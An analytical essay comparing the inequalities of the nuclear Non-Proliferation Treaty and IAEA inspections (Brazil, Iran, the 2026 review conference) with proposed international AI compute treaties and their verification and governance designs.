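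Brazil and the IAEA still have to decide on the procedures. Inspectors could, for example, count the fuel before it goes into the reactor, seal the reactor, check the seal when the submarine returns to port and count the fuel again when it comes out. Each step could reveal something the navy wants to hide, such as the design of the fuel or how long the submarine can operate without refuelling. Under Brazil's plan, ABACC would keep a record of the total quantity and composition of the material. The used fuel would return to ordinary safeguards once the navy had moved it from a cooling pool to dry storage.

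Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks, and made its first proposal in May 2022. Later that year the IAEA visited the facilities and proposed measures of its own. The IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024), a report to its Board, describes four further meetings and a workshop for Brazilian designers and regulators. Inspectors had also begun checking the design of a prototype reactor Brazil was building on land, using a procedure the three parties had worked out to protect sensitive information. The parties had not agreed on an arrangement by November 2024, and in May 2026 Brazil was still describing consultations.

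The IAEA's director general will send any arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", a step Australia supports in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna). The negotiators have plenty of time. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is now due in 2038, thirteen years late, and that the navy says it needs another US$194 million a year.

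An Additional Protocol could expose more of Brazil's submarine programme to inspectors, though it wouldn't forbid the submarine. Brazil insists that its right to use nuclear material for propulsion doesn't depend on signing a protocol or oblige it to sign one. But Aramar houses Brazil's centrifuges and is also a centre of the submarine programme. Under a protocol, Brazil would have to describe every building on a nuclear site there, and inspectors could ask to see more than the rooms where nuclear material is kept.

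Australia and South Korea also plan to have nuclear submarines, and both have an Additional Protocol. Australia is negotiating its own arrangement with the IAEA for submarines whose reactors will arrive sealed and already fuelled. South Korea told the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin similar talks and reaffirmed its commitment to its Additional Protocol, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*.

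These cases show that a state can have both, but neither country has an enrichment industry to protect. They also suggest that Brazil's refusal may make its own talks harder. If a submarine's fuel is out of sight in Australia, inspectors can use the Protocol to look for a secret plant that could turn missing fuel into bomb material. They have much less power to look in Brazil, so the special procedures have to provide more of the assurance.

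The IAEA has other sources of information. In 2024, after reports that France would go on helping Brazil with its submarines, the agency wrote to France asking for anything relevant under France's own protocol. France replied that it was working on the conventional parts of the submarines and would keep reporting whatever the protocol required. Brazil might regard a nuclear-weapon state's protocol as a gesture, but France's gave the IAEA some information about the programme in Brazil, a non-nuclear-weapon state that had refused to sign a protocol.

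### What refusal has cost

Without a protocol, Brazil can't receive the IAEA's broader conclusion, so it can't qualify for the lighter routine of integrated safeguards either.

In January 2026 ABACC posted a notice of a paper, *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors*, about the possible effect in Brazil. A rough calculation suggests that the effect would be small. Brazil has two working power reactors. If inspectors now visit each one every three months and cut that to once a year, Brazil would have six fewer visits a year, out of about 60. Unannounced inspections would offset part of that reduction.

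Refusing the protocol could have hurt Brazil's nuclear trade much more than it did. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, spent years discussing whether to require a protocol from any country buying enrichment or reprocessing technology. Brazil and Argentina both belong to the group, which makes decisions by consensus, so they could block a rule that shut them out.

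In June 2011 the group agreed on compromise wording. Suppliers should approve such sales only if the buyer has comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force "or, pending this", is applying appropriate safeguards agreements that include a regional system to account for nuclear material, such as the one ABACC runs.

Duarte explains that the rule's wording can be read in two ways. Brazil and Argentina take it to mean that ABACC is enough and that they have no duty to sign a protocol later. Other analysts point to the words "pending this", which seem to treat ABACC as a temporary substitute. The second reading fits the English better, since it's odd to describe a permanent alternative as pending something else. But the rule sets no deadline, so Brazil can wait indefinitely without losing its eligibility.

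Each supplier can still turn down an eligible buyer, but the rule removed the most obvious penalty for refusing the protocol. Brazil also needed these imports less than most buyers, because it already had its own enrichment technology and, as of 2022, had no reprocessing plants or plans to build them.

The remaining drawback of refusing is suspicion, which is hard to measure. Luis Bitencourt, speaking alongside Abdenur in 2004, said there was some resentment in Brazil that the argument over inspections had revived questions about the country's intentions. Brazil could answer some of those questions by accepting a protocol, but its governments have evidently decided that they can tolerate the suspicion.

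### Protest or self-interest?

Brazil's complaint about inequality is older than its submarine project. In the 1960s, while the superpowers were drafting the NPT, Brazilian diplomats objected to dividing the world into two fixed classes of state. Brazil also has more cause to complain than some countries that have signed protocols, such as Germany and Japan. Those two have no nuclear weapons of their own, but American ones protect them, while Brazil belongs to no nuclear alliance.

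Brazil has also worked for disarmament through diplomacy. As a member of the New Agenda Coalition, it helped draft the thirteen disarmament steps that the NPT's members adopted in 2000. In 2016 it was one of six countries that led the UN resolution to start negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its support at home has been less consistent. The ban treaty went to Brazil's Congress in 2018 and made no progress under President Jair Bolsonaro, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

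Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 despite its objection in principle to unequal treatment. The treaty was as unequal as it had been thirty years earlier, and the parties had just extended it indefinitely. Duarte's account of the decision is mostly about the disadvantages of staying out. Nearly every other country had joined, Brazil risked isolation, its peaceful intentions were in doubt, and it was finding important industrial materials harder to buy. Brazil accepted the larger inequality when staying out began to harm it. It still refuses the Protocol, which is a smaller step, and has suffered much less for doing so.

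In 2004 Abdenur had reservations about the Protocol but left open the possibility of signing, while the 2008 defence strategy made signing depend on disarmament. This change needs explaining, because the nuclear-weapon states' disarmament record had not become much worse in those four years. The submarine project, however, was progressing again. Brazil concluded a defence agreement with France in 2008, and French help with the vessel's conventional parts began that year. The defence strategy also called for national autonomy in nuclear technology.

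That timing isn't conclusive, because the supplier countries' exemption for India gave Brazil a new grievance in the same year. Some Brazilian officials already thought that joining the treaty had been a mistake, and they could now point to India, which had stayed out, built nuclear weapons and still been allowed nuclear trade.

The two motives are hard to separate partly because both concern Brazil's rank in the world. When President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva visited Aramar in August 2026, he said that a country of Brazil's size couldn't go through life with its head bowed. He added that the submarine would help it stand shoulder to shoulder with members of the Security Council, the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. Disarmament would end the higher status of the five nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear submarine would bring Brazil a little closer to that status, since those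 five are the only NPT members that now have one.

Protecting technology seems to be a stronger motive than objecting to inequality. Brazil resisted inspectors at Resende to protect its technology, even though it had already accepted the agreement they were working under, and in 1998 it yielded to pressure despite its objection to inequality. The objection still matters because many other non-nuclear-weapon states respect it as a reason for refusing, while they would not respect a wish to hide a centrifuge.

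Once the submarine is finished, it may be easier to tell whether Brazil refuses the protocol because of unequal treatment. If Brazil and the IAEA agree on procedures that protect the navy's secrets, and Brazil still won't sign a protocol that offers its workshops similar protection, unequal treatment will become a more convincing explanation.

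## Has resentment weakened nuclear inspections?

Brazil's refusal of the Additional Protocol keeps inspectors from searching widely in a country that enriches uranium. A common, much broader claim is that the NPT's unequal duties have weakened inspections everywhere, because states that feel cheated cooperate less. The Protocol is a good test of this claim because it gave non-nuclear-weapon states a large new duty and added very little to the duties of the five nuclear-weapon states, so a resentful government had an obvious reason to refuse it.

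Most governments accepted the Additional Protocol. Australia brought its protocol into force in December 1997, seven months after the IAEA's Board approved the model text. The totals below come from Hibbs and, for 2025, from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). They include the five nuclear-weapon states.

| Date | States with an Additional Protocol in force |
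|---|---|
| December 2009 | 94 |
| May 2010 | 100 |
| June 2011 | 109 |
| February 2012 | 115 |
| June 2025 | 144 |

Guinea and Somalia added protocols in 2026, according to the European Union.

About ten states a year brought Additional Protocols into force between December 2009 and February 2012, but only about two a year have done so since. The number of states left to join also fell, but not fivefold, so those that remained must have been less willing or less able. The slowdown doesn't show that resentment was growing. All non-nuclear-weapon states live with the same inequality, and about three-quarters of them have accepted the Protocol anyway, so the rest either mind the inequality much more or have other reasons for not joining.

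### Who has stayed out, and why?

At the end of 2025, 44 states, not counting North Korea, had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. Eleven of the 44 have very little nuclear material and still use the outdated version of the small quantities protocol. For countries like these, the most likely reason for not having an Additional Protocol is a lack of administrative capacity. A state needs staff to write the declarations and answer the IAEA's questions, and Hibbs notes that many Caribbean and Pacific states had no diplomats in Vienna or Geneva to deal with the agency. He thought developing countries would be more willing to spend scarce money on the Protocol if the IAEA also helped with their development.

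Recent cases fit this explanation. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* records that Timor-Leste brought its safeguards agreement and its protocol into force on the same day in 2024. IAEA staff took part in an event for Guinea in the year to June 2025, and Guinea completed both agreements the following year. The nuclear-weapon states did nothing in the meantime to make the treaty more equal.

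Egypt objects on political grounds, saying it will not accept a protocol until Israel joins the NPT, which would require Israel to give up its nuclear weapons. Regional rivalry explains this better than resentment of the five nuclear-weapon states, since Egypt's condition would still not be met if the United States and France opened every civilian plant to inspectors. Egypt may also want secrecy. Hibbs writes that between 2004 and 2006 the IAEA found discrepancies that pointed to possible undeclared processing of nuclear material in Egypt. Without a protocol, the agency could follow them up only if Egypt chose to let inspectors in.

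Syria made much the same argument about Israel, but secrecy better explains its resistance to inspections. The IAEA's Board found that Syria had failed to declare a reactor, which Israeli aircraft had destroyed in 2007, and Syria then refused the agency's requests for further visits. By September 2026, Bashar al-Assad had fallen, though Israel still had its nuclear weapons. That month the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Syria's cooperation had settled the open questions from Assad's rule, according to NTV's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* (2026).

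Argentina stays out of the Protocol mainly because Brazil does. The two countries coordinate their policy, and Hibbs thought in 2012 that Argentina might accept a protocol if Brazil did but wouldn't move alone. He also noted that Argentina rarely explained its objection, while Brazil had a detailed case. At the 2026 review conference, Argentina asked for the word "voluntary" next to a mention of the Protocol, and for a paragraph recognising bilateral and regional verification, such as its own arrangement with Brazil.

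Iran has treated the Protocol as something to bargain with. It began applying it voluntarily in 2003, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had hidden nuclear activities since 1985, and stopped about three years later. It applied the Protocol again from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. Its parliament required it to stop in February 2021, after almost three years of American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Hibbs attributes the first long gap partly to intelligence that other governments had given the IAEA about undeclared weapons work, since the Protocol would have required Iran to disclose any such activity.

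A few cases are harder to interpret. Algeria signed an additional protocol in 2018, more than thirteen years after the IAEA's Board approved it, and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Algeria probably wouldn't have signed if it objected on principle.

Brazil is the only country with a substantial nuclear industry that justifies its refusal mainly by the conduct of the nuclear-weapon states, but it seems to be motivated more by protecting its technology. Hibbs lists Venezuela among the states that object on broad political grounds, but Venezuela has much less for inspectors to see.

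### Why the Protocol is still voluntary

Resentment may have weakened inspections more by blocking stricter rules than by causing individual refusals. At the 2010 review conference, some states proposed treating the Additional Protocol as an essential part of comprehensive safeguards or making it a legal obligation. The conference endorsed neither proposal. It only encouraged states without a protocol to bring one into force "as soon as possible" and to apply it provisionally until then.

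Later texts still treat the Additional Protocol as voluntary. The IAEA's General Conference stated in 2021 that concluding a protocol is a state's "sovereign decision", and the draft final document of the 2022 review conference repeated the phrase, adding that a protocol is binding once in force. Hiroshima for Peace quotes both. The European Union calls comprehensive safeguards and the Protocol together "the current verification standard under the NPT", but it still has to encourage the remaining states to sign.

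The complaint about inequality made it respectable to oppose a compulsory Additional Protocol. That probably mattered, but nobody can say whether the proposal would have passed without that complaint. Review conferences work by consensus, so any state without a protocol could block the proposal, whatever its real reason. Brazil could point to the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, Egypt could point to Israel, and a government with something to hide could use either argument.

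Making the additional protocol compulsory might not have achieved much either. Each state has to conclude its own protocol with the IAEA, and a vote by the treaty's members in New York can't do that for it. Article III already makes comprehensive safeguards agreements compulsory and sets a deadline, yet Somalia took decades to bring one into force. The rule would have had more effect on a country like Brazil, which cares about its record of keeping its commitments. It would also have given suppliers of nuclear technology a stronger reason to insist on a protocol instead of accepting the compromise they reached in 2011.

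### The dispute over the state-level concept

The IAEA has also met resistance to how it decides where to send inspectors. It used to plan inspections largely by type of facility, with similar checks for similar plants in any country. Under its "state-level concept", staff now look at a country as a whole and ask how it could get material for a bomb.

The IAEA describes how this works for states that have the broader conclusion:

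1. A team assigned to the state maps each possible route to a bomb, such as diverting declared plutonium, misusing an enrichment plant or building a secret one.
2. The team estimates how long each route would take. Two years or less is "near term", two to five years "medium term" and anything longer "long term".
3. Short routes, and those that use separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that can make them, get higher detection goals.
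4. The team turns the goals into targets for detecting each step, then chooses the inspections and other checks that will meet them. One visit can serve several targets.

Two imaginary countries have identical safeguards agreements and protocols. One has a large enrichment plant and could produce bomb material within months, so inspectors go there often. The other has one small research reactor and would first have to build a secret plutonium plant, which might take six years. Inspectors rarely visit that country, and analysts in Vienna watch for purchases and research that would suggest such a plant.

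Tailoring inspections to each country makes sense technically, but it gives officials in Vienna more discretion. A government that already thinks the system is rigged may suspect that friends of the United States will get lighter inspections. Using the same checklist everywhere wastes effort, but anyone can see that it treats countries alike.

Russia also objected to wider IAEA authority, although it benefits from the inequality that other opponents disliked. It feared "mission creep" into states without comprehensive agreements, as Hibbs describes in Arms Control Wonk. Russia was protecting its exemption from the heavier duties, so resentment can't explain its objection.

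The IAEA went ahead with the concept but had to explain it. Its secretariat did so in a 2013 paper and a supplementary document a year later, and the General Conference has since welcomed the clarifications in the second document. Between 2019 and 2023, the IAEA reworked the method to make the results more consistent from one state to another. Experts from the European Commission and thirteen countries, including Brazil and Russia, helped define a standard secret plant, with standard processing times, so that every team would start from the same assumptions.

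By June 2025 the IAEA had used the reworked method for 45 states. The expected number of inspections and other field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. The IAEA says the method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination" and doesn't change anyone's legal rights. This is the agency's judgement of its own work, and outsiders can't check it country by country because the individual plans are confidential. The complaints don't seem to have weakened inspections, though they probably slowed the new method down and made it more uniform.

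The IAEA hasn't applied the method to the nuclear-weapon states. It will first adapt the method for states without the broader conclusion and for those without a protocol, and then assess whether to apply it under the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offer agreements.

### What blocked the 2026 review conference?

Hibbs thinks most non-nuclear-weapon states care far more about disarmament than about fairness in safeguards, which counts against the claim that unequal inspection drives discontent. More recent evidence supports this. The UNODA yearbook's account of a 2024 meeting to prepare for the next review conference describes these states' growing frustration over disarmament. They resent the unequal right to have nuclear weapons much more than the unequal duty to accept inspections, so putting more inspectors in French power stations would do little to reduce their resentment.

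The review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, after four weeks, without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) gives the fullest account. The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, cut his draft from thirteen pages to eight in search of a text everyone could accept, but he never put it forward for adoption because he could see there was no consensus.

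The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

Disarmament was the other large dispute. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The last draft called on them only to hold a "constructive dialogue".

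Iran prevented the document's adoption, but the five nuclear-weapon states had already removed much of what might have made it worthwhile. Many non-nuclear-weapon states were unhappy with the result, but a group that included Brazil, Egypt and South Africa said afterwards that such states had shown "considerable flexibility". The American delegate said he had been ready to accept the final draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of failure, but says another dispute might have caused the conference to fail anyway. Delegates also disagreed over North Korea's weapons and Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

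The two earlier failures had different causes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia blocked it over references to Zaporizhzhia. Inspection did come up in 2026, in Argentina's request for the word "voluntary", but neither Flatoff and Kimball nor Chatham House names unequal inspection as a cause of the failure. The safeguards agreements stayed in force throughout, so the lack of a final document didn't close any plants to inspectors.

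### Iran and the attacks on inspected sites

Iran's grievance is different from Brazil's. Iran was a non-nuclear-weapon state with inspectors in its facilities when two nuclear-armed states bombed them. The main events up to the end of 2025 appear in an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, whose text the Iranian outlet Tabnak (2026) published:

- On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities.
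- Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors for their safety.
- On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement.
- On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections.
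- On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

Until early 2026, Iran still admitted inspectors to the facilities that the attacks had missed, as the IAEA (2026) told its Board in March. A second war began on 28 February, with new strikes on nuclear sites, and the agency withdrew its inspectors again. They have since returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they have had no access to any other facility.

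In its November report, the IAEA therefore says it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, which is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The newspaper also reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's demands.

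Iran and its critics disagree about who is to blame. In February 2026 Iran wrote that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to a June report by the IAEA (2026). Australia's mission in Vienna and the European Union insist that Iran return to full compliance. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says it cannot reach a conclusion because of Iran's lack of cooperation.

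The bombing explains why inspectors left and why a ruined enrichment hall may be unsafe to enter, but it explains less well why Iran won't even send a written account of its uranium. Iran might reply that such an account would help its enemies. The Board wants to know the uranium's location, amount and form, which would also be useful to an air force planning another strike.

At the review conference, Iran and some other states stressed that the attacks had violated international law and nuclear safety principles. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the conflict had harmed the safeguards system (IAEA 2026). Both complaints are serious, but neither is a claim that accepting inspectors is no longer worth it, and Flatoff and Kimball don't report any other government threatening to admit fewer inspectors.

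A government could still draw that lesson privately. One reason to accept inspectors is that they can reassure a worried enemy, and they didn't do that for Iran. But Iran is an awkward example to generalise from, because it had no protocol in force, it had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and the Board had found it in breach the day before the first attack. A state with a clean record might decide that fuller cooperation is safer, or that only a bomb would have prevented the attacks.

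States' behaviour after attacks on nuclear sites doesn't settle the matter. Chatham House points out that after Israel destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq in 1981, the NPT's members still reached consensus at their next review conference, in 1985. Guinea and Somalia accepted inspectors after the strikes on Iran, but they have no nuclear plants that could be attacked. South Korea, which has a large nuclear industry and a hostile neighbour, reaffirmed its commitment to the Protocol in September 2026, but it also has American troops on its soil, so it doesn't have to rely on inspectors for protection.

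## Which AI treaty proposals would treat states unequally?

Researchers have proposed several ways to control compute by treaty, but no government has adopted any. Most proposals borrow openly from the nuclear record, though not all repeat the NPT's four inequalities: who may hold a dangerous technology, who must admit inspectors, where inspectors actually go, and who controls the inspecting body.

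### What AI inspectors would check

Inspectors would probably begin with a register of chips, much as IAEA inspectors begin with a state's accounts of its uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes giving every advanced AI chip a unique number and recording each change of owner from the factory to the chip's destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start with: the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible for it.

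Inspectors would then visit data centres to check that the chips were there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors counting chips and setting up cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but governments have to let the inspectors in. Belfield suggests that inspectors at very large sites check only a random sample of chips or racks (the cabinets that hold them) for tampering with their monitoring features.

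Sampling works better for chips than for plutonium, because a state could build a bomb from one missing container out of 800, while a developer needs thousands of chips to train a leading model. If an operator had tampered with 5 per cent of the racks in a large data centre, inspectors who checked 60 racks at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered rack.

Finding out what the chips have been doing is harder. One method, called compute accounting, measures work in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The operator logs every job, and inspectors test some of the entries, for example by rerunning part of a job on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. They then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

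Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and each chip could perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in good conditions. A forbidden run would take roughly 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for about 96 per cent of them to rule out a forbidden run that month. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.6 per cent, the same problem that inspectors face at large plutonium plants.

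Scher and Thiergart also like a method that doesn't require inspectors to see any code. The operator would connect chips in groups of, for example, 128. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but the group's connection to the outside would be slow. A group could still send text answers to users, but groups couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model together.

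Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper without formal peer review, separate declared uses of compute from undeclared ones. Inspectors need to know that the declared uses are what the operator claims, and also that nobody is using chips secretly, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. IAEA inspectors in Iraq had hardly looked for anything undeclared. To cover both, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

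| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems; operators might have to replace older chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data to compare with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and other signs of how much work the chips did | Analysts need separate computers that both sides trust |
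| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | They depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states can't easily check it |

If fully developed, each layer could in theory verify compliance by itself. Governments could use the three that rely on people fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until much more research is done. In the meantime, a treaty would have to rely more on national intelligence, which would favour the strongest states, since few others could spy effectively on the United States or China.

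### Chips in exchange for compliance

Belfield imagines an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set standards for developing the most advanced AI and monitor compliance with them. His "Secure Chips Agreement" would back up the agency as the NPT backs up the IAEA. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state not found compliant with the agency's safeguards.

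He thinks such a refusal would matter because chips become outdated so quickly that a stockpile wouldn't help for long. Excluded states would also struggle to find another seller. Many steps in making AI chips are each handled by only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear-related equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Permission would be unequal, since only some states could buy the best chips. But a state's status would depend on its conduct, not on a fixed date as in the NPT. A state that adopted the required rules and passed the checks could start importing the chips.

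Belfield admits that critics could accuse his proposal, like the NPT, of setting up "an unfair divide" between states that are allowed to possess a dangerous capability and states that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import many advanced chips but had no effective rules for the most advanced AI when he wrote, and he expects that they might resent the limits. China might see the agreement as hostile.

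Belfield answers that American export controls already affect the whole world, and that the agreement would at least offer excluded states a way back in. That's a reasonable defence for states that can't buy the chips now, but a state that already can would be accepting new checks just to keep what it had. The defence is also weaker for China, because Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. In that case, China could meet every technical standard and still need its rivals to certify it.

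Every member, including the United States, would have the same duty to accept inspections. Belfield would limit any inspections to the largest clusters of chips. He notes that governments have mostly applied extra scrutiny starting at around 10²⁶ operations, which only a few companies could reach. Inspectors would therefore spend much of their time in the country with the most advanced AI, whereas NPT inspectors spend very little time in the five nuclear-weapon states.

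The United States would have the same duty as the United Arab Emirates but much less reason to fear the penalty for breaking it. If the Emirates failed its checks, it would lose its supply of chips. To punish the United States in the same way, Taiwan, the Netherlands or another ally would have to cut off its part of the supply chain. Belfield points out elsewhere in the paper that America's East Asian allies rely on it for their defence, so they would be unlikely to try.

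Belfield also proposes a US-led project in which allies and companies would pool resources to train the most advanced systems. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers of partners differed in how much they paid, how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft. Combined with the Secure Chips Agreement, the project could let its members build systems that most other states couldn't. Countries would join by contributing money and being allied with the United States.

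### One set of limits, two governments in charge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, because it thinks the likely result is human extinction. Four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. Its main limits apply to every party, including the United States and China:

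- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor.

These limits would stop the leading AI states from training models with as much computation as they use now. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would have been illegal under them. The NPT put no such limit on the five nuclear-weapon states.

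The 16-chip limit is meant to make cheating too slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, they could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴.

Even so, equal limits would preserve some of the leaders' advantage. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The owners of these models could keep running them, while a country that started later could never legally train an equivalent from scratch. The treaty's starting date would work a little like the NPT's cut-off date. The effect would be milder because anyone can download many of these models, although nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

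The draft would also make it hard for countries without a chip industry to build one. It presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, but sales of the machines that make those chips would need the agreement of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China.

### What would each party have to show?

Every party would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites and send a register of those clusters to the treaty's technical body. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and the party would have to update it at least every 90 days. Each party would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements could monitor the sites continuously. If the technical body couldn't be sure what the chips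 were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

This is far more than the nuclear-weapon states accepted in their voluntary offer agreements. Most of the monitoring would take place in countries with large data centres, and Scher and colleagues suggest that sites previously used to train the most advanced models may need closer monitoring. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, including TSMC's in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under a separate arrangement, and the researchers suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

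The low thresholds would bring many weaker states under inspection too. A university with three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have a cluster that its government had to declare. Under Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have little to see in most countries. A compute treaty's thresholds could therefore affect how the burden is shared as much as its wording about rights and duties does.

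The 120-day deadline also looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. The draft's appendix estimates that finding and registering clusters of about 16 H100s would take until the second year. A government could miss the deadline without hiding anything, especially if it had few officials to search for chips.

The draft allows less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites that are sensitive for national security. Any party could use this rule, but it would most help countries with large military and intelligence data centres. It is narrower than the national security exclusion in the American Additional Protocol, because the technical body would still have to verify that nobody was using the site for dangerous AI work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might think it unfair to treat sites differently.

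### Who gets to inspect whom?

The draft gives the United States and China several powers that other parties don't have. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The two countries could also interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Each would run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered.

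Other parties can still take part in on-site inspections while countries are moving their chips into declared sites. They can also use their own satellites and intelligence services, and can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site anywhere in another party's territory. If the Executive Council approves the request, the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must accept the inspectors. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

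But the Council has to approve a challenge inspection unanimously. Brazil would therefore need American consent to have inspectors sent to a suspected secret data centre in Nevada, while the United States would need only China's consent to have them sent to one in Brazil. The Council also decides by consensus whether a party has broken the treaty, so the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against themselves.

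Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board is much less unequal, because none of its members has a veto. Under the draft, the Council could also amend the treaty by itself. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council wouldn't have to adopt them.

A government that disliked an amendment could leave after giving 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable all its larger clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, so it would lose most of its AI industry. Other states could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

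Only Council members pay for the treaty's regular budget, which partly compensates the other parties. The draft also lets the Council expand, and the researchers expect that other powerful states might negotiate seats.

They defend the arrangement by saying that no agreement would work without the United States and China, that neither would trust anyone else's checks, and that a small Council can respond quickly. This explains why each would insist on inspecting the other, but not why they should also be the ones to approve a medium-sized training run in Brazil, which a neutral inspector could do.

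### The same limits with a larger council

MIRI's limits on training don't require a council of two. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and the same 16-chip limit. But it would create an international agency in which each party has one vote at an annual conference.

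The agency's council has 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, and the other ten go to elected members from different regions. A simple majority can approve a challenge inspection, so if all 15 members voted, eight votes could send inspectors to Nevada even if the United States and China objected.

The agency's own staff would review medium-sized training runs and would keep the details from all parties unless they found a violation. Every party would contribute to the budget, on a scale based on the United Nations' scale. Control would still be slightly unequal, because Britain, France and Russia would have permanent seats while Japan and India would have to win election. But no state could veto inspections.

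### Two powers checking each other

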